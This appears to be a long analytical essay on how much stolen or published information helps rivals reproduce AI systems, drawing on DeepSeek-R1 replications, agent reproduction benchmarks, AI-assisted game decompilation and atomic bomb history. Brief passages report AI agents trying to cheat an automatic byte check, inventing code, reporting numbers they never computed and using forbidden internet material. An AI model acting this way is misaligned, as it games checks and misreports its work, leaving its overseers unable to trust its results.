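DeepMind had revealed less about AlphaFold 2 when it won a protein-prediction contest in late 2020. Outsiders knew the general design, a single network that turned sets of related protein sequences into a three-dimensional shape. They didn't know the exact architecture, the training objective, or the tricks that made it work. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 with a system called RoseTTAFold, which it published on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full paper.

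Reading from a graph, Epoch AI put RoseTTAFold's average score at 80.3 and AlphaFold 2's at 90.2, on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the real protein shapes. Epoch AI estimates that the academics used about half as much compute as DeepMind, so missing know-how may not explain the whole gap. Working from an outline, the academics got most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy in seven months. DeepMind then published the details, so it is unknown how much longer they would have needed to match it.

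### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had trained o1. *Open-R1*, the announcement of a project to reproduce such a model by Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open AI models, called the recipe a "well kept secret". In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1.

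Four months is only a rough measure of how long DeepSeek needed to catch up, because both companies had started before September. DeepSeek had published R1's training algorithm in early 2024. OpenAI had kept o1 secret for about ten months, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They count from November 2023, when an OpenAI project known as Q* already existed. A spy who stole the idea then could have given a rival a ten-month start on everyone who waited for the announcement. That seems a bigger gain than a rival was likely to make by stealing the details afterwards.

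Some rivals may have needed only OpenAI's announcement to reimplement reasoning models. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic did so within about two weeks, and thought this plausible. If so, this was probably an early working version, since Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025. Buck and Anders repeat another rumour, that OpenAI had wrongly assumed the other companies already knew the method.

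DeepSeek was much more open, publishing R1's weights and a report on its training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) examines the first version of that report step by step. DeepSeek first made a model called R1-Zero by giving an existing language model problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for correct answers in the right format. It avoided using a second neural network as the judge, because in large runs the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. R1 itself was trained in four stages, starting with a small set of worked examples and alternating between training on examples and training by reward. The report also described two approaches that had failed, but it came without the training code or data and left out many of the settings.

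### Seventeen points short

Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and at Tsinghua University soon found that much was missing from DeepSeek's published description. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-32B, a freely available model on which DeepSeek had also tried its method. They measured progress by the average score over 32 attempts at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek had scored 47%, but their first run reached only 30%. By 17 March, eight weeks after R1's release, they had reached 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek and published their code and data.

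They had started with DeepSeek's published algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and a program gives each a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens in the others less likely.

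In the first runs, the model's answers to a given problem soon became nearly identical, so it had little chance of finding better ones. The team traced this to clipping, a safeguard that normally stops one update from raising or lowering a token's probability by more than about 20%. Under this limit, a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Unusual but promising steps therefore became more likely only slowly. The team's fix, Clip-Higher, raised the upper limit to 28%. They left the lower limit alone because relaxing it would have let the probability of rare tokens fall to zero.

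Some problems also taught the model nothing. When all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every answer's score equals the group average, so its advantage is zero. As the model improved, it got all 16 answers right on more problems, which left fewer useful problems in each batch and made the updates noisier. *Dynamic sampling* discards these all-right and all-wrong problems and draws new ones until the batch is full. Each step requires generating more answers, but training takes fewer steps.

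GRPO also gave too little weight to the tokens in long answers. It averages over the tokens in each answer, then across answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. The model learned less from good long reasoning, and GRPO barely discouraged long stretches of gibberish and repetition. The team switched to a *token-level loss*, which gives every token in the batch the same weight.

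The last problem was answers that ran over the length limit. The system cut them off and penalised them, even when the reasoning so far was sound, which gave the model a confusing signal. The team first ignored these answers during training, then added a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches its maximum at 20,480. They call the two measures *overlong reward shaping*.

| Change, in the order added | AIME score after it |
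|---|---|
| Basic GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that were cut off | 36 |
| Clip-Higher | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for length | 41 |
| Token-level loss | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the team added the changes, since they didn't report testing every change alone. Token-level loss added only a point, but the team valued it for making training more stable.

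Yu and colleagues reached DeepSeek's score, but it's also unclear whether DeepSeek used the same four techniques. They suggested only that DeepSeek's report may have omitted critical details, and their recipe differs from DeepSeek's in other ways. They dropped a penalty that DeepSeek used to keep the model from straying too far from its starting point. They also collected about 17,000 mathematics problems and had a language model reword questions where necessary, so that every answer was a whole number that a simple program could check.

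### Open-R1 and other open versions

About a week after R1's release, Hugging Face began Open-R1, a public project to reproduce it. The project aimed to rebuild the training pipeline and the artificial data that DeepSeek had generated for it, which Hugging Face called the "missing pieces". More than 25,000 people bookmarked Open-R1, but it seems never to have been finished. By April 2026, nobody had added code for seven months, according to the activity record in Ecosyste.ms' *Open R1*, and the project's front page still described it as a work in progress. This is weak evidence that R1 was hard to reproduce, because other groups had published working systems by then and Hugging Face had less reason to finish.

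Many of those groups had help from R1 itself. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication studies, lists the starting point of each model. Skywork-OR1, DeepScaleR and several others began with smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so they already had some of its reasoning ability. They are better evidence of what a follower can do with a leader's outputs than with a description alone. The ByteDance team's result is better evidence of what a description makes possible, since Qwen2.5-32B came out before R1.

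Later in 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released Olmo 3 with its training data and code. Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text. Its training also included distillation. A newcomer can now start from a complete working example of a reasoning model, which nobody outside the leading companies had in early 2025.

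### Withheld or tacit

Most of the details missing from R1's report seem to have been withheld rather than tacit. Each of the ByteDance team's four techniques is a line or two of mathematics or a changed setting, and the team found them all within two months. DeepSeek also later wrote down much of what it had left out. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the company added technical details at the reviewers' request before *Nature* published a version of the paper in September 2025. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes R1-Zero's learning rate, the number of problems in each step and the total number of steps.

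One of the new figures is the clipping limit. According to a summary of the *Nature* version, BestHub's *How DeepSeek-R1's Reinforcement Learning Redefined LLM Reasoning*, DeepSeek set it to 10, fifty times the usual 0.2, so a token with a probability of 1% could rise to 11% in one update. A thief with the training code would have had the value on the first day. If the summary is right, DeepSeek had already loosened the limit that ByteDance's researchers had to track down for themselves, although it may have used a different value in its test on Qwen2.5-32B.

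But recovering withheld details takes skill, and the ByteDance team was unusually well prepared. Five of its members had just studied why a related algorithm breaks down during long reasoning, and others had helped build the open training software that the project used. A program can mark AIME answers, so the team also knew from the start that it was 17 points short of its target and could check whether each change helped. Researchers have since begun to assign this kind of search to AI agents.

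Some of the skill is hard to write down as instructions. Yu and colleagues warn that small differences in data or settings can grow into large ones, and that even carefully reasoned changes often don't have the expected effect. They watched the length of the answers, the rewards and the variety of the model's output to judge whether a run was deteriorating. Rewards alone could mislead them, because the final reward on the training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on new ones. Meta's engineers had used similar judgement to decide which saved copy to go back to. Both teams published the signals they watched, which should help others, but a newcomer would probably still need some practice reading them.

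The training data is harder to recover by experiment. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the scientists who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. But a critic complained in Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the main text describes the training data in a single sentence, despite 83 pages of supplementary material. A follower can't find out by experiment what was in the dataset, only whether a substitute works as well. ByteDance's researchers could build a substitute for the mathematics data because a program can check the answers. R1 also trained on writing and general questions, which have no such simple check.

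## Experiments in which AI agents rebuild published work

The ByteDance researchers could check every answer automatically, but they still had to decide for themselves what to change next. Since 2025, several groups have given AI agents both jobs and measured how much of a published result the agents can rebuild. Each agent receives some of what a thief might take, such as code, notes on a method or a written account of it. These experiments therefore bear on the suggestion from the 2019 exchange that automated testing could make up for a newcomer's lack of engineering intuition.

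### Hints for a three-minute training run

The NanoGPT speedrun is an online competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants train the model on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. The model has 124 million weights, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Between June 2024 and May 2025, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Each record came with its full training script and a summary of what had changed.

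Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned this history into 19 tasks. In each one, an AI agent received the script behind one record and had to match the next. Some agents got nothing else. Others got hints about what the next record-holder had changed, in up to three forms: pseudocode, which sets out the steps in a form close to program code, a description in plain prose, and a miniature research paper. The agent wrote a new script, ran it, read a summary of the result and tried again, for up to 20 hours. Its score was the share of the human speed-up that it recovered:

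share recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If the old record is 10 minutes, the new one is 8 and the agent manages 9, it has recovered 50%.

Without a hint, none of the four models in the study recovered more than 20% on average. OpenAI's o3-mini generally did best with hints. The ranges below cover five ways of organising the search.

| What o3-mini received besides the old script | Average share recovered |
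|---|---|
| Nothing | Under 20% |
| Prose description | 16–26% |
| Miniature paper | 12–25% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| Pseudocode and prose | 27–38% |
| All three | 24–46% |

If a hint stands in for a stolen note, its form matters a great deal. A rival who overheard an insight in a phone call would have something like the prose description. A page of pseudocode from an engineer's notebook would have helped these agents about twice as much. Even with the best hints, the agents recovered less than half of the speed-up, although they started from a complete working script and could time every attempt exactly.

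The agents could see from the running time whether a change had worked, but they made poor use of the results. Writing many separate scripts and keeping the fastest worked about as well as repeatedly refining the best one so far. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, and the researchers suspect that it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. One record relied on FlexAttention, a programming tool so new that it may not have been in the models' training data. When the researchers gave o3-mini an explanation of the tool with examples, its share on that task fell from 10% to 6%. Agents working on stolen code might have similar trouble with a leader's in-house tools.

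In another experiment, o3-mini had to build on its own earlier scripts instead of starting each task from the human record. With every hint available, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. A rival that stole one version of a program and then relied on agents like this to keep up would soon have fallen behind, even if it kept stealing notes.

Agents have improved a lot since early 2025. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) cites a May 2026 report by the AI company Prime Intellect on autonomous AI research for the speedrun, but nobody seems to have published a 2026 score on the benchmark itself. The nearest substitute is PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours and a single chip to improve a freely available language model by further training. The agent gets no hints and has no particular human method to copy. The best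 score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% the following March, according to issue 468 of Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI*. By August 2026 it was 44.7%, not far below a human baseline of 51.1%.

The start-up Intology set that record with Locus, a research harness running Claude Opus 5. The same model scored 34.1% without a special harness, so Locus added over ten points. Intology also ran Locus on its own version of the test with more than 4,000 chip-hours, where it scored 51.6%. That beat the official version of the small model being trained, which human engineers had taught to follow instructions. A rival with plenty of chips can evidently use them to make some of the improvements that would otherwise require skilled engineers, at least for a small model.

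### From a paper to working code

The speedrun agents began with code that already worked. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from a team at OpenAI, set a harder task, in which the agent started from a research paper and wrote all the code from scratch. The team chose 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. The agent could browse the internet but could not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. It had to produce programs that a single command could run on a fresh machine to regenerate the paper's results.

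The OpenAI team worked with an author of each paper to break it into small requirements, 8,316 in all, each of which a submission either met or failed. Writing the list for a single paper took weeks. Some requirements covered whether the code for a step looked right, others whether the step had actually run, and others whether the results matched the paper. Each had a weight for its importance, and the score was the weighted share that the submission met. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so a language model did it for about $66. In a test comparing its grades with those of human graders, the model scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing gets about 0.49.

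The best agent in the main experiment, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, or 24.4% when the researchers stopped it from finishing early and prompted it to work in small steps. On a version of the test that graded only whether the code looked right, o1 scored 43.4%. Scores on the two versions were only weakly related, so reading a copy's code would have revealed little about whether it worked.

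The team also recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and only the best of the three attempts counted. On the three papers with full results, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. In the first hour, o1 wrote a lot of code, but it hardly improved after that. The humans started slowly, perhaps because they were reading, and overtook o1 after about 24 hours.

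PaperBench measures only part of the missing know-how, because the agents received a page of clarifications from each paper's authors along with the paper. These clarifications filled some of the gaps that a real follower would have to fill alone. The authors' own code was often incomplete or contained bugs, so it wouldn't get full marks, and someone who stole it would often have to repair it first.

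By October 2026, agents did much better on a similar test, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which sets 93 tasks from a range of scientific fields. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% in about six hours per task, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 58% in under five. The two tests use different papers, so the difference between the earlier 21% and this 59% doesn't measure progress, but agents can clearly now do most of the work on a typical paper in an afternoon. They rarely finish, though. GPT-6 Astra passed 90% on only 13 of the 93 tasks. It averaged about 73% for modelling, 69% for execution and 53% for validation, where the agent has to show that its results hold up.

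Agents showed a similar pattern on physics papers earlier in the year. The best system in *PRBench* (2026) scored 34%, and no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish. The agents often understood a method but then implemented it wrongly or mixed up its conventions. Some reported plausible numbers they had never computed. Scores like this go out of date quickly. On MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, the best result rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

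Another benchmark, CORE-Bench, most closely matches the situation of someone with stolen code. According to Zhao and colleagues, the agent gets the original researchers' code and has to install it, run it and interpret the results. The benchmark's makers declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, scored about 95% once they had corrected grading errors. Agents can now do most of the work of getting someone else's research code to run. They still struggle to rebuild the work without the code, so having it saves them a good deal of effort. But CORE-Bench uses code that researchers published so that others could run it, and a company's internal code may depend on private data, special hardware and other programs that the thief didn't get.

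### Three kinds of missing knowledge

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a mostly Chinese team, addresses tacit knowledge directly. The team borrowed three categories of it from Collins, the sociologist who studied the laser builders, and designed a step to recover each.

*Relational* knowledge is what authors leave out because they expect readers to know the earlier work. The PaperRepro system looks for this knowledge in the code of the papers that the target paper cites. Five AI reviewers rank these papers by how useful their code is likely to be. The system then sorts each component of the new program into parts to reuse, parts to adapt and parts to write from scratch.

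*Somatic* knowledge is a practitioner's feel for the work. Collins used the word for skills of the body, which software doesn't need. Li and colleagues stretch it to cover judgements engineers make by watching a program run, such as whether a calculation is numerically stable. PaperRepro recovers these judgements by repeatedly running the code, comparing the result with the figures in the paper and making repairs.

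*Collective* knowledge consists of a research community's shared habits. PaperRepro practised on 191 papers, grouped by how similar their methods were. It recorded only patterns that recurred in at least half of a group and improved results on other papers. In one field, the first round of practice produced basic engineering rules, the second added training tricks, and the third added broader advice about method, such as keeping part of the design simple.

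The team tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graph-structured data. They measured the performance gap between each rebuilt program and the authors' own. If the authors' program scores 80 and the copy scores 72, the gap is 10%, and a copy that won't run has a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.0%, compared with 34.7% for the best earlier system, which also borrows code from cited papers, and 66.0% for a general-purpose coding agent. All three used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the difference came from the procedure around it.

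The researchers then removed one step at a time. With every step included, the gap was 10–11% in the two fields they tested this way.

| Knowledge | How PaperRepro recovers it | Gap without this step |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Reuses and adapts code from cited papers | 22–25% |
| Somatic | Runs the program, checks the results and repairs it | 50–52% |
| Collective | Applies patterns found by rebuilding many similar papers | 37–39% |

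This is good evidence for the optimist in the 2019 thread. Running the program and checking it helped more than any other step, and it replaced something that Li and colleagues attribute to experience and intuition. But they define tacit knowledge as what their agent can't work out from the paper alone and can work out with code from other papers and the results of running code. The experiment therefore could not have found know-how that code and testing can't reveal.

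PaperRepro also had a lot of public code to draw on. In two of the fields, it copied or adapted more than 70% of its first draft from earlier papers. A follower trying to reproduce a leading developer's newest training method would have far less to copy from, because the leader's closest earlier work is secret too. A thief who took several years of a company's code, rather than just the latest version, would have more to copy from.

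Records of people at work may be worth stealing for the same reason. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to capture what good mathematics tutors do when a child makes a mistake (*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*). In interviews, expert tutors had already described their approach as a three-step procedure. Cho and colleagues gave a language model examples of how experts and novices had replied to pupils, and had it write its own guidance. Novices who trained with the model's guidance came closer to expert scores than those who trained with the experts' description.

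The model had learned things about how the experts communicated that the experts hadn't mentioned. Teaching arithmetic to children is very different from training language models, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with engineers. If the result carries over, though, a company's chat messages, code reviews and training logs could give a rival more of the company's know-how than the official documentation would. That possibility complicates Collins's and Naur's argument, because both studied people who had to learn from what experts wrote down or told them.

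### Commercial games rebuilt from finished programs

Hobbyists who decompile video games produced the most dramatic results of 2026. Companies sell video games as machine code, which a processor can run but people can hardly read. *Decompilation* means working backwards from machine code to source code that a person can understand and change. In the strictest form, matching decompilation, the original compiler must turn the new source into machine code that is byte-for-byte identical to the original. A medium-sized game used to take a group of volunteers years.

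On 15 October the website decomp.dev, where many of them tracked their progress, announced that it was closing. Its administrator, known as Encounter, said that AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation" (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). Projects no longer needed many people with different skills, and strangers were taking unfinished human work and racing to complete it with AI.

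*The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* describes how its writer used Claude Code to decompile Snowboard Kids 2, a Nintendo 64 game. A short program picks the easiest function (a small unit of code) that nobody has matched yet and gives it to the agent. The agent writes a version, compiles it and compares the bytes with the original. If they match, it saves the work. If it has made no progress after about ten attempts, it adds the function to a list of difficult ones and moves on. According to Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, the share of matched code had risen from 20% to 25% in about ten weeks. After the loop began running unattended, the share reached 45% in about two weeks. The loop took the easy functions first, so the pace was bound to slow, but a newer model later matched five of seven functions that an older one had failed to match.

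TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the boom partly to this "answer key", which lets agents work for hours without a person grading the results. It also points out that volunteers had already put five or six years of work into many of the games in the headlines, and that the tools for taking programs apart had matured. In those cases AI finished the job, so the few weeks it needed are a poor guide to how long a whole game would take.

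In the summer of 2026, the programmer Maurice Heumann set AI agents to rebuild a first-person shooter without an answer key. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, from 2009. Heumann's *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026) reports that three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game. The rebuilt version started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and its code was very readable.

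It was also wrong, because the agents had invented some of the game's logic and removed parts they considered unnecessary. They once replaced a direct memory look-up with a method that was orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent accepted changes like these because nobody had defined what counted as correct. Heumann had asked for a modernised version of the game as well as a faithful one, so a difference from the original wasn't necessarily a mistake. When the coding agents added a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to believe the comment instead of checking the original.

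Heumann gave up on modernising for the time being and added an automatic check that passed or failed each function. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents first tried to cheat the check. After three months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. Heumann estimated that the project had used 600 to 700 billion tokens, which cost about €1,200 through subscriptions and would have cost at least $200,000 without them.

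For a rival, this means that having a finished program is now closer to having its source code. But decompiled code doesn't include the original comments, such as the one about failed retries in Claude Code, or any record of what the makers tried before. And as with Naur's compiler, a programmer can't learn from an answer key how the game should change.

Some people are also cloning software without any original code to match. By October, mostly functional copies of Adobe's design programs and Microsoft Office were circulating, according to Koebler. A developer can check that such a clone opens a file or draws a line, but a "mostly functional" clone may still have many errors that only regular users would find, as early versions of Claw Code did.

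### What a useful test needs

The agents did best where a test was quick, needed few resources and was close to the real goal. Checking a decompiled function takes a compiler and a byte comparison, and the result is objective. PaperRepro had the published paper's figures as a target. In PaperBench, the agents never saw the list of requirements, and o1 stopped improving after an hour, although weaker models and harder papers may have limited the results just as much.

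Even an excellent test doesn't guarantee success, because an agent also has to come up with attempts worth testing. Timing the speedrun attempts was about as good as a test can be, but the agents of early 2025 still recovered less than half of the gains. Newer models come up with better attempts, so the same test should help a follower more now than it did then.

The test also has to be hard to fool. Heumann's agents looked for ways around the byte check, and some of the physics agents made up data. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of their 646 runs because the agents used forbidden material from the internet. A follower that lets agents work unattended needs someone who can tell a real pass from a false one, and that person needs some of the engineering judgement the agents were supposed to replace.

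Changes are much harder to test when training a large model than in the speedrun. An agent could run 400 three-minute speedruns in 20 hours and learn from all of them. Meta's final run for OPT-175B occupied 992 chips for two months. It used more chip-hours than three million speedruns and produced one result. If a large model performs worse than expected, its developers can't easily tell which of many choices was responsible, and they can't afford to repeat the run with each one changed.

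An agent can learn something before a training run ends because it can monitor the loss continuously. But early signals like this are only proxies for the real test, and someone has to know how far to trust them, as the teams at Meta and ByteDance did.

A thief might be able to improve the test. A rival that stole the leader's training code, data and a log of the loss at every step could start the same run and compare its own loss with the leader's during the first few hours. If the two diverged, it would know at once that something was wrong with its setup, much as NovelAI's users did when their test picture came out differently. The losses would probably not match exactly on different chips, and none of these experiments tried the comparison. Still, it would let an agent check part of a months-long run, which a rival with only the published paper couldn't do. The log wouldn't help the rival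 train a better model than the leader's, because it covers only the leader's run.

### What small trials can stand in for

Developers avoid the cost of large runs by trying ideas on small models first, which works for some ideas. The best example comes from the speedrun, where entrants invented Muon, an *optimizer* (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). Other researchers later found that Muon also helped train much larger language models. Agents that can run thousands of small trials should therefore be able to find some techniques that matter to leading developers, or recover them from a hint. They can also catch most plain bugs this way.

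Other results don't hold when the scale changes, as with some of the settings for OPT-175B. A single machine with eight chips also can't reproduce the faults that appear when a thousand chips run together for weeks. Zhao and colleagues say their benchmark leaves out training across many machines, among other things. They also note that agents doing real research may have to choose their own measures of progress along the way, whereas the speedrun supplies one.

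Designing the small trial also takes skill. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), agents had 60 minutes and one chip to replicate a paper's findings, so they often had to shrink the original experiment. Leading agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, still had plenty of room to improve. Papers on language models were among the hardest to replicate, those on classical machine learning were the easiest, and newer papers were harder than older ones. The researchers suspect that the models had read less about newer papers in training, and that experiments using more compute are harder to scale down sensibly. A leader's newest methods would be difficult for both reasons. The agent has to decide which parts of the experiment it can shrink without losing the effect it is looking for, and it can't check that decision without running the full-sized version.

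## The Soviet atomic bomb: four years with the design in hand

The Soviet scientists who copied the American atomic bomb could not fully check their work on a small scale either. Theirs is the best-known case of a follower absorbing stolen technology. They received a description of the bomb in 1945 and exploded a near copy of it in August 1949. For most of those four years the Soviet Union had no plutonium to put in a bomb, so the period includes more than the time needed to follow the design.

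### What the spies delivered

Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme to build the bomb. The most important were Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, and Ted Hall, an American physicist who offered to spy in 1944, aged 19. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of extracts from a history of the hydrogen bomb, reports that in September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, was working through about 3,000 pages of new material. It also reports that another Soviet physicist found about 10,000 pages in the intelligence service's safes after the war.

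In June 1945, a month before the first American test, Fuchs gave his courier a description of the *implosion* bomb. Hall also supplied the design. A shell of high explosive surrounds a ball of plutonium and squeezes it from all sides until it can sustain a chain reaction. The explosive is made up of blocks that focus the blast inward like lenses and must all go off at almost the same instant. A small device at the centre, called the initiator, then releases a burst of neutrons to start the reaction.

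Other reports covered the industrial side, including methods of separating uranium-235 (the rare form of uranium that can also fuel a bomb), plans of a plant in Tennessee and data on a Canadian reactor. The spies could not supply enough fuel for a bomb, which takes kilograms. One of them delivered 162 micrograms of uranium-235. On 11 August 1945 the US government itself published the Smyth Report, an official history that explained in general terms how the project had produced its uranium and plutonium but left out implosion.

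### Where the four years went

The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, just over 49 months after the first American test on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union took the first 17 of those months to achieve a chain reaction, which Kurchatov's group did in a small experimental reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946. A reactor takes tonnes of very pure uranium, but Soviet ore was poor, and the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best ore. In 1945 a Soviet search team in occupied Germany found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds, which Kurchatov reckoned had saved about a year.

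Almost 18 months later, on 10 June 1948, engineers in the Urals started a reactor big enough to make plutonium for weapons. Producing the plutonium took most of the 14 months between then and the bomb test. The uranium had to spend months in the reactor, and then chemists dissolved it, extracted the plutonium and turned it into metal for the core. They had enough for one bomb by the summer of 1949, and the project tested it that August.

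The Americans had taken about as long over these stages. They started their first reactor in December 1942, 31 months before their first test, and the Soviet Union took 32 months. This suggests that plutonium production determined the date of the Soviet test. If the bomb's designers had finished a year earlier, they would still have had to wait for the plutonium.

The Soviet team still had much to do once it had the design. According to the sociologist MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's documents in the second half of 1945. They had begun a design of their own but decided that copying the American one would be safer. When Khariton asked for 70 people for the new design centre, Arzamas-16, someone asked why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number.

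The scientists had little manufacturing experience, and they had the most trouble learning to make the parts. Even with the stolen documents, chemical engineers had to work out for themselves how to cast large, uniform blocks of high explosive, then run long series of tests to make sure the blocks detonated predictably. Setting off all the charges simultaneously was another problem. In 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer, General Dukhov, to take over the engineering and put another senior engineer in charge of the electrical system.

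The Soviets spent part of the same period checking the intelligence, because the documents could have been American disinformation and the project's leaders had reason to think that Stalin would have them executed if the test failed. Having the design from two spies made it easier to check, but Khariton said that Soviet scientists and engineers still "had to do all the same calculations and experiments" as the Americans. Khariton wanted credit for his own people, but the size of the staff supports his claim.

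The Soviets did all this while also working on uranium and plutonium, so nobody can say how much of the four years it would have taken by itself. MacKenzie concedes this and thinks it rules out any statement of the form "it takes so many years to design a nuclear weapon".

### How much time espionage saved

The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged from the best available estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. If so, it was six or seven years behind the Americans in 1945. It took four years to build a bomb with the stolen design, so espionage saved two or three. Holloway thinks the Soviet project could use the stolen material so well because its physicists were already very good. Before the German invasion, they had gone a long way towards working out the conditions for a chain reaction.

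In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Michael Gordin considered it an open question whether the stolen intelligence saved the Soviet project any time, because the project spent so much effort checking and adapting it. He accepted that the intelligence removed a lot of uncertainty.

Holloway's estimate seems closer to the truth, because checking an answer is usually quicker than finding it. Los Alamos had worked on a simpler plutonium bomb, which fired one piece of metal into another like a gun, until measurements in 1944 showed that it would probably fizzle. Soviet scientists could skip that mistake. They also knew that plutonium worked, so they could concentrate on it and leave uranium-235 for later, while the Americans had pursued both at once.

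However, the Soviets could have learned some of this without spying. The explosions of 1945 proved that a bomb was possible, and anyone could read in the Smyth Report that the Americans had made both fuels. An estimate of the time saved by theft has to exclude these facts. If the plutonium supply determined the date of the first test, the stolen diagram of the bomb probably saved less time than the stolen information about reactors and fuel, because a team that knew how to build the bomb would still have been waiting for its core. In September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter, more powerful bomb of its own design. That fits Holloway's date, although by then its makers had learned a lot from building the copy.

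### Britain had the people

More than 20 scientists from Britain had worked at Los Alamos, some of them in central roles. After Congress ended the collaboration in 1946, Britain set out to copy the same bomb. The veterans compiled a working manual from memory. Fuchs was especially useful because he remembered so much and had taken papers with him. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, points out that both countries relied on Fuchs, who worked for Britain in person and had given documents to the Soviet Union.

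Britain began work on its bomb in 1947 and held its first test in October 1952. According to MacKenzie, the British veterans of the wartime American project could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but their knowledge of how to work plutonium was "sketchy", and none of them could make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't attack. They had left detailed experimental results behind in America and had to obtain them again. They felt confident about the explosive lenses, but the blocks shrank unevenly in their moulds. Nobody found a way to prevent this, so the team filled the gaps with PVC adhesive tape. In 1944 the planners had expected the whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 over 1,000 were working on weapons alone.

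Britain took five years, a year longer than the Soviet Union, even though its scientists had personal experience of the bomb. This suggests that such experience was not the main bottleneck. Britain had less money for producing plutonium, and other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff. It also spent some of the five years changing the design its scientists remembered. The British thought it unsafe to take off with a fully assembled bomb and wanted to insert the core during the flight, but then worried that this might accidentally set off a chain reaction. They altered the centre of the bomb in 1950 and again in 1951.

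### Bomb design as a craft

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used these histories to argue that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge. They reasoned that if nobody passes this knowledge on in person, someone has to create it again, which may be as hard as it was the first time. A country that works only from documents should therefore take about as long as the original inventors, and may end up with a slightly different bomb. They thought the Soviet and British bombs fitted both predictions.

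They concluded that if everyone stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for, say, two generations, the knowledge might disappear with the last designers. The diagrams would survive, but the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and a later generation would have to invent them again.

Their best evidence came from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s the laboratories had very detailed simulation programs, many with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, but designers still didn't trust them on their own. One designer said that the programs explained at best 95% of what happened in an explosion, and sometimes only 50%. A prediction counted as pretty good if the actual force of the explosion came within 25% of it, and sometimes nobody knew why a program had given the right answer.

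Where the programs fell short, designers relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a program to believe and which small changes would matter. A new designer with a background in the right physics took about five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to train fully. The United States had only about fifty good designers. One tried to put all of their knowledge into a secret textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

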